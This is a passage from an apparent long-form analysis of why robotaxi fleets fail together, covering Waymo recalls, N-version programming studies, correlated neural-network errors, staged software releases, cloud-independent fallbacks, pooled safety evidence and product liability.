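Hardware differences cause some cars to fail where others don't only when m is about the same size as s or smaller. These are borderline cases, and most of them probably involve perception. A cone at the limit of a camera's range or a sign half hidden by a lorry may be just clear enough for one car and not for the next. In such a scene, a fleet with varied sensors would have fewer cars failing together, although in the 4,000-car example even a perfect split between cars that fail and cars that don't barely lowered the variance.

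A wrong priority in planning usually produces a much larger m. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to passing close to a lorry and a penalty of 3 to entering a coned-off lane. It will choose the closed lane, and a 1% error in either number will not change that. Waymo cited placing too much priority on avoiding other hazards as one of the two causes of its freeway incidents. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in April 2026 had detected that the water might be too deep. A cleaner or better calibrated camera would have given it the same information and presumably led to the same decision.

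The distinction between perception and planning is not exact. The school bus defect was in the software's predictions and priorities, but a car moved off only when the software calculated that the car was in the way, and that calculation may often have been close to the threshold. A perception error, on the other hand, can have a very large m, as the 120 failures of Model A suggest. If the training data contained nothing like the scene, the model may be confidently wrong, and small changes to the image will not correct the error.

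Waymo's filings do not contain the margins, so outsiders cannot tell which of its defects were borderline. Waymo could find out by replaying a recorded scene thousands of times with small changes to calibration, brightness and sensor noise. If the simulated car enters the closed lane every time, hardware differences do not protect against that defect. If it enters in half the replays, the defect is borderline, and a modest improvement to the model might remove it.

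### Failures that hardware variance adds

In the table, 16% of cars fail at m/s = −1, even though the shared model produces the right action on a typical car. Variance prevents some failures when the model is slightly wrong and causes some when it is slightly right. If both kinds of scene are equally common, the average number of failures stays the same. A good model will be slightly right more often than slightly wrong, so more variance probably increases its total failures.

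The extra failures can also recur in the same cars. A bent camera mount stays bent until somebody repairs it, so a car like B3 may detect pedestrians late on every trip. The fleet's average would hardly change, and tests of the software on a well-calibrated car would not reveal the problem. To find it, the operator would have to compare individual cars, for example by checking how far away each one usually detects pedestrians.

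A new chip can introduce a defect that every car with that chip shares. Wen and colleagues found that some unstable calculations gave "not a number", a marker for an invalid result, on NVIDIA's processor but infinity on AMD's and Intel's. On the Mac, some common operations silently turned this marker into zero. A car's safety check that looked for the marker could miss a broken sensor reading on such a chip. An operator that bought different chips to reduce correlated failure would need to test the driving system thoroughly on each one.

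Differences in arithmetic also make incidents harder to investigate, because an engineer who replays a car's log on a data-centre processor may get a different decision in the borderline cases that most need explaining. This is one reason to remove the variation. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in their language models, which made the main calculations identical to the last digit on all three types of processor.

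## Different hardware generations and independently built drivers

Cars that differ only in camera alignment or rounding still run the same driving system. Operators can make their cars differ much more, for example by fitting new sensors, retraining the networks or using a second driving system built by another team. The table orders these options roughly by how much they change the car.

| Difference between two cars | What the cars still share | Faults that might affect only one of them |
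|---|---|---|
| New sensors, same software | Training data, planning, hand-written rules | Missing an object at the limit of one sensor's range |
| Weights retrained for each hardware class | The company's driving logs, most other code | Scenes that one network happens to learn better |
| Different weights in every car | The company's driving logs, all other code | Near-ties, and attacks designed for one set of weights |
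| A separately built ADS | Roads, traffic law, published research, perhaps suppliers | Many errors in perception and planning |
| Another operator | Streets, power supply, phone networks | All of these, plus failures of cloud servers and remote assistance |

Waymo's sixth generation has new sensors and may also have retrained weights.

### Two generations in the same recalls

Waymo's recalls allow a rough comparison of the two generations. The flood recall of May 2026 covered both, and so did the two November recalls, according to Rivers. The June recall for freeway construction zones covered only the fifth generation.

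Waymo left the new Ojai vans out of the June recall because they could not yet drive on freeways without a human driver, according to its filing with NHTSA. InsideEVs correctly inferred that the vans "should not be affected", but attributed this to their use of the sixth generation. Waymo did not claim that the vans handled cones any better, and a van might have made the same mistake if the company had allowed it on the freeway. The November recall for closed freeway lanes included the sixth generation, which suggests that Waymo did not expect the new sensors to prevent the error.

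The faults make this plausible. The car in the April flood had already detected the water. In the case behind the other November recall, something blocked the car's view of a police officer and would probably have blocked most other cameras and lidars in the same position. Both mistakes came from what the software did next. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists the two generations as separate products but gives one description of the problem for both and attributes it to the software.

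The school bus recall shows even more clearly that a fault can come from the software. Waymo identified the faulty component by software release in its filing with NHTSA, and the cars had the same sensors before and after the faulty release was installed.

However, the scope of a recall doesn't measure how often cars fail. Waymo chose the cars for the May and June recalls by checking whether each could drive without a human and which software it had. It did not need to show that a sixth-generation car had ever failed. The May filing describes one event and does not give the car's generation. Waymo also had little reason to leave out a car it was unsure about, because it owns the whole fleet and can change it remotely. If a car it left out later failed, it could have to issue another recall.

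The sixth generation was probably a small part of the fleet that spring. The May recall covered 3,791 cars across both generations, and the June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation cars alone, including cars built up to 19 May. Unless Waymo added several hundred fifth-generation cars in the month between the recalls, the May total cannot have included many sixth-generation cars.

A proper comparison would need incident counts and mileage for each generation, and even then we could learn little from them so far. Rivers counts 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. If sixth-generation cars had driven a tenth of the freeway miles and were as likely to fail per mile as the others, there would still be a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none of the 11 incidents involved one.

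The small share also limits how much a new generation could help. In the 4,000-car example, if each hardware class has its own independent defect days and makes up a share s of the fleet, then

variance ≈ 1,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Splitting the fleet into two equal classes reduces the variance to 500. A 90/10 split reduces it only to 820, even though the two classes have no defect days in common.

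### Faults in one kind of computer

Some defects are specific to one piece of hardware. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 older Model S and Model X cars because a memory chip in their touchscreen computer wore out after a limited number of writes, which could leave the driver without a reversing camera. Later cars with a different computer did not have this problem.

The recalled cars all had the same weak chip, but they didn't all fail at once because each chip wore out according to its own use. Hardware usually fails this way. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) points out that engineers who install spare hardware assume that the parts wear out independently and share no design faults. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design faults, which are the same in every copy.

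A hardware design fault can also cause sudden failures. If a chip model made errors above a certain temperature, every car with that chip might fail on the same hot afternoon, but a fleet with two kinds of chip would keep some of its cars running. Having more than one hardware class is therefore useful protection against hardware faults. Most of the faults in Waymo's recalls were in software, though, and keeping those from affecting every car would require running different software on some of them.

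### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have studied independently built software since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test cases.

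The versions were very reliable. On average, each failed in about 700 of the million cases, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 130 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, nearly ten times as many, and in two of these, eight versions failed together.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it and said it examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. A second version can still be worth having when failures are not independent. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reviewed data from this experiment and from a programming competition with thousands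 of entrants, and found that using different versions together made failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also found clear evidence of a benefit, but no agreement on its size.

These gains come from running several versions in one system, where a good answer can replace a bad one. Giving each half of a fleet its own driver would only spread the failures over more days.

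### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Take all the teams that could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. An easy input has a θ close to 0, and one that defeats almost everyone has a θ close to 1. The chance that a random team's version fails on a random input is the average of θ:

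p = E[θ]

Now pick two teams separately. On a given input x, the chance that both versions fail is θ(x)², so over all inputs it is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be p². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

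Suppose that half of all possible drivers fail on 1% of road scenes, and one driver in 1,000 fails on each of the other scenes. The chance that a given driver fails on a random scene is then p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599. The chance that two separately built drivers both fail is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0025, about 70 times the p² expected if their failures were independent. Of the scenes on which one driver fails, the other also fails on 42%.

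Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own θ, and

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods find the same inputs hard. It can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, suppose that each driver has its own 1% of hard scenes and finds the other driver's hard scenes easy:

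| | Failures of one driver per million scenes | Scenes on which both fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes equally hard | 5,990 | 36 |
| The same 1% hard for both drivers | 5,990 | 2,501 |
| A different 1% hard for each driver | 5,990 | 11 |

A company could try to reach the last row by building one driver around cameras and another around lidar. Low sun can blind a camera with little effect on lidar, while spray and exhaust steam reflect laser pulses. But in the scenes in Waymo's recalls, the difficulty is knowing which rule applies when cones contradict the lane markings or an officer waves traffic through a red light, and a different sensor does not resolve that.

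In the same model, adding drivers to a vote helps only on scenes that most possible drivers get right. On a scene that 60% of possible drivers get wrong, a majority of three separately built drivers is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

Robotaxi companies are also less separate than the model assumes. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that most such models rest on very restrictive assumptions and fit best when teams work in strict isolation. Engineers move between robotaxi companies and read the same research, and the companies may buy the same chips. Two teams inside one company would probably share much more, including driving logs.

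### Errors that trained networks share

Neural networks get their weights from training, so their mistakes do not come from a programmer misreading a specification. Separately trained networks still make many of the same mistakes. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs, then measured the correlation between each pair's errors.

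When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Using a different network design or method of choosing the starting weights hardly changed it. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, but also made them less accurate. On the photographs, average accuracy fell from about 72% to 66%.

Even the lower correlations remove most of the benefit of a second network. If each network fails with a small probability p and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both fail is about ρp + p². If p is one in 1,000, two independent networks would both fail on one image in a million. At ρ = 0.6, they would both fail on about one in 1,700.

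Gottschalk and colleagues also divided the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. For networks trained on separate images, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.28 in the most uncertain group and almost exactly 1 in the most confident group. Some of the confident "errors" may be images with wrong labels, but the pattern is discouraging for fleets because a second network is least likely to correct the first network's confident mistakes.

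Road scenes give a similar picture. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, drove a simulated car through a virtual town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five front cameras, up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre. In one test, the same network processed the images from different cameras. In the other, different networks processed the images from the central camera. An error could be a missed object or a false detection:

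| Number of cameras or networks | Errors common to all: one network, several cameras | Errors common to all: several networks, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |

Changing the network reduced shared errors much more than moving the camera did. Two networks given the same image shared about as few errors as one network given images from five cameras. The cameras were all of one type, so they differed much less than Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation sensors do, but the result suggests that a company wanting fewer shared errors should change the software first.

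The errors were still far from independent. If they had been independent, two equally accurate networks would have had about 4% in common instead of 10%, and five would have had about 0.03% instead of 4%. The overlap also depended on how much the networks' designs differed. Pairs from the YOLO family, a popular line of fast object detectors, had about 15% of errors in common, while one pair with quite different designs had 7%. Retraining the newest version of an existing network for a new hardware class would probably produce an overlap similar to that of the YOLO pairs.

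The percentages in the table also assume that the system always picks the correct answer when the networks disagree. Real voting rules do worse. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single network scored 0.588, and voting raised that to at most 0.609 for the combinations of up to five networks in the table. Voting among cameras that fed the same network lowered the score.

Little theory exists to predict these correlations. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes limits on them as desirable but not yet derived, even for simple models. An operator therefore has to measure how many errors its drivers share, and measure again after each update.

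Bloomfield and colleagues show why one measurement is not enough. They trained a network to detect attacks in internet traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but nearly half of its remaining errors, 784 cases, were ones it had previously classified correctly. If a retrained camera network newly fails on a scene that the lidar system already gets wrong, both systems now fail there, even though the camera network is better on average. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test for this in a vehicle but saw no evidence to rule it out.

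### Different weights in every car

A company could also give each car its own network. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposes something close to this as a defence against deliberate attacks. Someone who has a copy of a car's network can design stickers that make it misread a road sign, and the same stickers may fool every other car with that network. Under the proposal, each car creates several new networks after it leaves the factory and uses them together to detect such attacks. The attacker doesn't have these networks, so they cannot easily design stickers that fool them.

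The defence relies on such stickers exploiting fine details of one set of weights, so that they often fail against another. It would probably help less with ordinary driving defects, because the high correlations in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining on the same logs from a different starting point leaves most of the same gaps.

Giving each car weights from a separate training run could greatly reduce the clustering of failures in scenes of medium difficulty. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a network that drives into a particular closure, and that 100 cars reach it before anyone reacts. If all the cars have the same weights, there is a 30% chance that all 100 drive in and a 70% chance that none does. If each car has its own weights, about 30 drive in. The average is 30 either way, but separate weights make it practically impossible for all 100 to drive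 in. They hardly help if 95% of training runs produce a network that drives into the closure, because about 95 cars would still do so.

Giving each car individual weights would also raise the chance that at least one of the first seven cars drives into a closure, from 30% when they all share one network to 92%. The operator could use that early incident to warn the remaining 93 cars, which might lower the average number of failures, but there would be no benefit if it took a day to react.

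Testing each car's network would be difficult because one car drives too little for its own record to show how safe its network is. In February 2026, Waymo's cars each drove about 1,300 miles a week on average. By Waymo's own comparison, human drivers have a crash that causes serious injury or worse about once every 4.7 million miles. At that weekly rate, one car would need nearly 70 years to drive that far.

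The company could instead test a sample of networks from the same training process. Eckhardt and Lee make a similar comparison with hardware, where engineers test some devices of a type to predict how reliable others will be. But a sample shows how safe the average network is, and could easily miss one bad network in 4,000. Simulation would help, since a company can run every network through the same difficult scenes, but the computing required would grow with the fleet.

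### Several operators in one city

When two companies operate in the same city, it has two separately built drivers, and neither company has to pay for both. Tesla and Waymo, for example, use different sensors, computers and driving logs. This comes closer to Littlewood and Miller's deliberately different methods than anything one company is likely to build alone. Each company also has its own cloud servers and remote assistance staff, so if one had a failure like the one in Wuhan, the other's cars would probably keep running.

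The benefit depends on how evenly the companies split the city's robotaxis. If the companies' defect days are independent, the formula for hardware classes also applies to their shares of the cars. An even split between two companies halves the variance. If one has 80% of the cars, the variance falls by only about a third, and a defect in the larger company's fleet can still block many streets.

Rival fleets also share their surroundings. A blackout puts out the traffic signals for all of them, and a failed phone network may cut off every company that uses it. Their cars can obstruct one another, so a line of stalled Waymos may trap a Tesla whose software is working correctly. And if both companies' cars respond to a lost connection or an unclear scene by stopping in the lane, they will block the same road even though their software was written separately.

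Companies may also be slow to learn from each other's mistakes. A Part 573 report is public, so any company can read how Waymo's cars entered closed lanes and test its own cars on similar scenes. But the report does not contain the sensor recordings, so a rival may have to reconstruct the scene from a short description, while Waymo can use the original recordings to retrain the driver for every car in its fleet.

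### What a second driver costs

A company that builds two drivers has more defects to find. If each driver has 100 undiscovered defects and 42 of these are common to both, the company has 158 different defects to find, compared with 100 for a single driver. Once one driver fails, engineers can check the other for the same defect, but they may still have to repair each driver separately. Each driver also gets a smaller share of the test miles.

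Two driving systems in the same car would need much less testing than one if they failed independently, because a failure would require both to be wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that a company needs about three million test scenes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a single system fails at most once in a million scenes. With two independent systems, each would only need to fail at most once in 1,000 scenes, which takes about 3,700 failure-free scenes per system to show.

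But the company would first have to show that the systems are close enough to independent, which in this example means a correlation of about 0.001 or less. By their formula, that takes about 2.7 million test scenes, which eliminates nearly all the savings. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same objection to conventional software that must almost never fail. Experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and they did not consider the other arguments strong enough to justify assuming it.

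A second driver may still prevent many failures even if nobody can prove how many, and it does not have to be a complete ADS. A small, separately built checker that only recognises cones, flooded roads and stopped school buses would cost much less to test than a full driver, and the company could install it in every car. The checker would have to be able to override the main driver, though, and each false alarm could leave a car stopped in traffic. If the same shadow or roadside sign triggered a false alarm in every copy, many cars would stop at the same place.

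## Staged releases, operating limits and pooled data

An operator that runs the same weights in every car can still limit how many cars fail together. It can try new software on a few cars first, return to the old version if something breaks, keep cars off certain roads or out of certain weather, and build cars that can function for a while without the company's servers. These measures cost much less than building a second driving system. In the formula incidents = N × e × f, a staged release keeps N small while the software is new, a limit on roads or weather lowers e, and a repair lowers f.

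### What 200 cars can find in a week

In a staged release, the operator sends new software to part of the fleet and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it starts with 200 cars for seven days, which gives 1,400 vehicle-days. If each car has a chance q of meeting a trigger on any day, and always responds wrongly, the chance that the trial reveals the defect is

1 − (1 − q)^1400

| How often one car meets the trigger | Chance that the trial reveals it | Time 200 cars need for a 95% chance |
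|---|---|---|
| Once in 500 vehicle-days | 94% | 7.5 days |
| Once in 2,000 vehicle-days | 50% | 30 days |
| Once in 10,000 vehicle-days | 13% | 150 days |
| Once in 100,000 vehicle-days | 1.4% | About 4 years |

A trial of this size finds common faults but misses most rare ones. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 vehicle-days is rare for a single car, but a fleet of 4,000 cars would encounter it about 12 times a month. The trial has a 13% chance of finding such a trigger, and adding a second week with 1,000 cars raises that chance to 57%.

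These figures hold only if engineers notice every failure and the cars meet triggers independently. If engineers notice only one failure in five, the 94% in the first row falls to 43%. If all 200 cars work in one city and pass the same road closure every night, the trial tests the software on only one closure.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a citywide blackout, which affects all the cars on the same day or none of them. If a city has a serious blackout once in three years, a one-week trial has a 0.6% chance of including it, whether 200 cars take part or 2,000. Even a trial that included a blackout could mislead. In the earlier example with 70 remote agents, 600 cars that asked for help within five minutes had to wait up to seven minutes. With 200 cars, the longest wait would be under a minute and a half, which an engineer might well accept.

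Waymo's school bus defect seems to have gone undetected during a staged release, because the faulty software took nearly four weeks to reach most cars and the first known event came only after that. The 12 citations Waymo reported to NHTSA amount to about one per 13,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, if 200 cars had the release for the first 26 days, there was about a one-in-three chance of at least one citation between them. Engineers would have been more likely to find the defect by searching the logs for illegal passes, since many passes did not lead to a citation.

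### Two updates that went wrong

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. It affected about 8.5 million of them, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

The underlying defect dated from February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, while the program on the computer supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless while rules accepted any value in the 21st field, as they did in CrowdStrike's tests and in the first rules it sent out. In July, one rule required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Months of trouble-free use had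 provided no evidence about this fault, because no earlier rule had used the field.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage its rule files, which changed several times a day, so a customer that had stayed a version behind could still receive the faulty file, which CrowdStrike withdrew after 78 minutes.

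A short trial would almost certainly have caught this fault, because each computer crashed the next time Windows issued a certain kind of notification. A few hundred test machines would probably have failed within minutes. Mac and Linux computers kept working, so a business that used several operating systems still had some machines it could use.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the recommended repair was to start each one in safe mode and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online.

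Late on Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis sent Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids a software update that disabled some of them. The update was meant for the module that handles the car's data connection, but it could cause the processor controlling the hybrid drive to restart, and the car then lost power. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025) quotes an owner whose Wrangler shut off at 70 mph on an interstate the same day they installed the update.

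Stellantis cancelled the update that evening but could not remove copies that cars had already downloaded. It sent out a fix over the weekend, which reached only cars that were switched on and had good mobile coverage. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles and lists 100% of them as having the defect. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints by 14 October, while Stellantis knew of no crashes or injuries. None of these accounts describes a staged release. A weekend trial on 200 owners' Wranglers would probably have revealed the fault.

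Both faults appeared within hours, unlike a driving defect that shows up only when a car meets an unusual row of cones. For a robotaxi fleet, the closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's rule files is a change to maps or operating limits, which Waymo can make across its whole fleet within a day. A change made in response to a flood has to go out quickly, but running it on a few dozen cars first, even for half an hour, would reveal a mistake that makes a car stop or fail to start.

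### Going back to the old version

Rolling back to the previous software fixed the Jeeps. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) points out that this was safe because the update had not repaired anything critical. Before the rollback, many owners had their cars towed to a dealer.

Rolling back a driving model is harder to judge, because it restores the old version's defects. The school bus fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so rolling back would presumably have stopped it in October. The company wrote a new fix instead, perhaps because the August release had improved other things. Rolling back also doesn't help if the previous version has the same defect, as may well have been true of the freeway closures.

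An operator also has to keep the old version usable. If the new weights need a new map format, for example, the operator cannot go back by restoring only the old weights. Each car could store the complete previous release, including its maps and settings, and test it regularly.

### Keeping cars away from the trigger

On the day of the April 2026 incident, Waymo put flood-related limits on where its cars could drive, more than two weeks before a software repair. It also suspended service in the affected city, and later resumed driving there before it readmitted passengers, according to TTNews.

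The May freeway limits came one day after the seven Bay Area incidents, but repaired software took 29 days to reach the first cars and 42 to reach the last. Without the limits, the whole fleet could have kept encountering closures with the unrepaired software for at least four more weeks.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before every car had the new software. It may have sent only updated cars at first, though its filing with NHTSA does not specify this. The eight closed-lane incidents that Rivers counts between 1 October and 6 November came at least 14 weeks after the return began.

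Those incidents amount to about one per 20,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, a one-week trial with 200 cars would have had only a 7% chance of including an incident, and the trial would have had to run for 300 days to reach a 95% chance. A short trial on ordinary trips therefore could not have shown that the June repair was complete, though the quiet summer may have given Waymo good reason for confidence.

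An operator can improve these odds by seeking out the trigger. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, so 20 cars, each with a trained specialist at the wheel, could each drive past five closures a night, or 700 in total over a week. If the software misread one layout in 100, the cars would almost certainly encounter a failure, and the specialist could take over before the car entered the closed lane.

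After California restricted its freeway permit on 11 November, Waymo stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only to California, but cars in the other states used the same automated driver. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

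These limits work well for freeways, because the operator knows exactly where they are. They work less well for floods, because the operator has to rely on a forecast, and hardly at all for police officers directing traffic, who may be at any junction. To avoid school buses, an operator would have to withdraw its cars from many streets twice a day. Every limit also reduces the number of trips the company can provide, so it will want to lift the limit as soon as it believes the repair has worked. Waymo's return to freeways shows how hard it is to judge whether a repair has worked.

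### Managing without the cloud

Stoppages like those in San Francisco and Wuhan need a different kind of protection, since new weights would hardly have helped. A car does not block a lane if it can finish its trip, or at least reach a safe place to park, when the servers fail. To do that, it needs an onboard map, a rule for handling dark traffic signals without a remote answer, and a list of places where it may stop.

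The rule for a lost connection should also avoid stopping every car at the same moment. If each car parks ten minutes after losing contact, a server failure produces the same jam ten minutes later. Cars that instead finish their current trips and accept no new ones leave the road in different places over perhaps half an hour.

A car that keeps driving after losing contact with the servers cannot receive new flood warnings or road closure notices, so its information becomes more outdated the longer it drives. Finishing a short trip in dry weather is probably worth that risk, but finishing a long freeway trip in a storm may not be.

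The car should also be able to recover from a bad release by itself. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines by hand because a computer that crashes during startup cannot reliably download a fix. A robotaxi with the same problem would need a technician, and 4,000 of them would need far more technicians than any operator employs. A small startup program that returns to the last working release after two or three failed starts would avoid most of these visits.

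Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point to another advantage of simple fallbacks. A subsystem whose only job is to stop the car safely may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it with conventional methods. But it would still be the same in every car, so a fault in it could stop the whole fleet.

### The first failure warns every car

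Uniformity also has an advantage that a company would lose by splitting its fleet. The first failure comes sooner in a larger group of identical cars, and one repair then works for all of them. If a trigger reaches each car once in 10,000 days, the first failure among 4,000 identical cars comes after 10,000/4,000 = 2.5 days on average. In a hardware class of 1,000 cars with its own driver, it comes after ten days on average.

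Suppose that a repair takes a week from the first failure, and that each of four separate drivers has a different defect with a trigger of this frequency:

| | One driver in 4,000 cars | Four drivers in 1,000 cars each |
|---|---|---|
| Defects to find | 1 | 4 |
| Average wait for the first failure | 2.5 days | 10 days for each driver |
| Further failures during the repairs | 2.8 | 2.8 in total |
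| All failures before the last repair | 3.8 | 6.8 |

Every defect costs at least one failure to find, so the split fleet has three more.

The advantage depends on triggers reaching cars one at a time. If a storm floods half a city in an hour, the first failure comes too late to warn the other cars, and a fleet with several driving models may lose fewer cars. The wait for a first failure may also matter less than the time people take to understand it. Waymo took 38 days from its first known school bus event to approve a fix, so an event one week earlier or later would have made only a modest difference.

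Installing a repair in stages protects the fleet from a bad repair but leaves some cars with the old defect for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install the school bus fix, and the last citation came during that time. If it updated the cars at a steady rate, they spent about 18,000 vehicle-days waiting. At one citation per 13,000 vehicle-days, the delay would account for one or two citations. That seems acceptable for avoiding a faulty update in 3,067 cars, but the judgment would be different if the defect were killing people.

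### What pooled miles can show

Identical cars can also share the evidence about how safe they are. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, worked out a way to do this at City St George's, University of London. He divides driving into operating conditions, such as motorways in rain or city streets in sunshine, each with its own probability of an accident per mile. A car's overall risk is then

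risk per mile = sum over all conditions of (share of miles in that condition × accident probability in that condition)

The accident probabilities depend on the driving system, so they can be estimated from the whole fleet's record, while the shares come from each car's own log because they depend on where that car works.

Popov could not find public crash data with enough detail, so he used an invented example with five cars that each drive 100 miles. In the worst of his five conditions, the starting estimate is two accidents in 301 miles, or 0.66% per mile, which is far too high for a real robotaxi but makes the effect easy to see. With no further accidents, the estimate after n more miles in that condition is 2/(301 + n). The first car drives only seven miles in that condition, which lowers the estimate to 0.65% if only its data is used. Pooling the data from all five cars gives 127 miles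 and lowers the estimate to 0.47%.

Pooled data can hide the higher risk of a car that works in difficult conditions if the company looks only at the fleet's average. Popov's third car drives 45 of its 100 miles in the worst condition. Under his formulas, its expected risk is about 0.26% per mile, compared with 0.19% for the first car, although both have the same software. Popov suggests that manufacturers could issue warnings or recalls only for the cars whose conditions make them too dangerous. For Waymo, that might mean suspending freeway driving in one city but not in another.

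Popov's main calculation assumes that the accident probabilities in different conditions are unrelated. He acknowledges that one defect can cause accidents in several conditions, so accidents in one should also raise concern about the others. When he allowed for strong dependence in a simulation, the variance of the combined risk rose about fourfold. A fleet with one driving system probably has a good deal of this dependence, since the same networks drive in every condition.

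### What an update does to the old evidence

Miles from identical cars are easy to combine only while the software stays the same. After an update, the fleet's record describes the old software, and its value for assessing the new version depends on how sure the operator is that the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this doubt costs. They consider an assessor who wants 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than humans. In this case, 69 million miles without a death are enough. The company then releases a new version:

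| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death | Time for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 10 months |

The table uses Waymo's pace in February 2026. At that pace, a trial group of 200 cars would need about 17 months to drive 19 million miles. A company that updates its software every few weeks would never collect the 170 million miles for any one version.

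Reaching 80% confidence in the new version takes more miles than testing the first version from scratch because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new one. The assessor had a strong belief about the first version, based on its design and earlier checks, but believes only that the second is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues also calculate the most pessimistic result that these beliefs allow. If the company can justify the original 90% belief for the new version as well, it can start again and needs only 69 million miles.

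More driving with the old version can even reduce confidence in the update. After billions of miles without a death, the most pessimistic explanation is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is less safe. A perfect record fits that explanation very well, so the small initial doubt about the update grows.

An operator can keep using more of its existing safety evidence if it changes less of the system in each update. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most serious crashes and stays the same through every update, the overall crash rate may stay fairly constant even when the weights change. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because new weights make different mistakes and the subsystem may not catch them equally well.

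## Product liability when every vehicle has the same defect

After a crash between two human drivers, an injured person usually has to show that one of the drivers was negligent (did not take reasonable care). The evidence concerns that driver's conduct at the time, such as their speed or whether they were looking at a phone. If the car had no human driver, the claim is against a company, and much of it concerns how the company designed and tested its automated driving system. Every car in the fleet shares that design, so what one claimant proves about it may help others.

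A robotaxi company can face such a claim in two roles. As an operator, it has to take reasonable care in running its service, for example when deciding whether to keep its cars on freeways after several have entered closed lanes. As a manufacturer, it is subject to product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, which can make a company pay even if it was careful. This strict liability is settled law for ordinary goods, but it is less clear how far it covers software, or a company like Waymo that keeps its cars and sells only rides.

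Rustad (2023) proposed making software suppliers strictly liable for dangerously defective code in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, because suppliers now use licence contracts to disclaim warranties and cap damages. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argued that existing law can handle most of these questions without broad new liability statutes.

### Which kind of defect is it?

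American law distinguishes three kinds of product defect:

| Kind | Meaning | Possible robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | One unit differs from the maker's intended design | A car leaves the factory with a bent camera mount |
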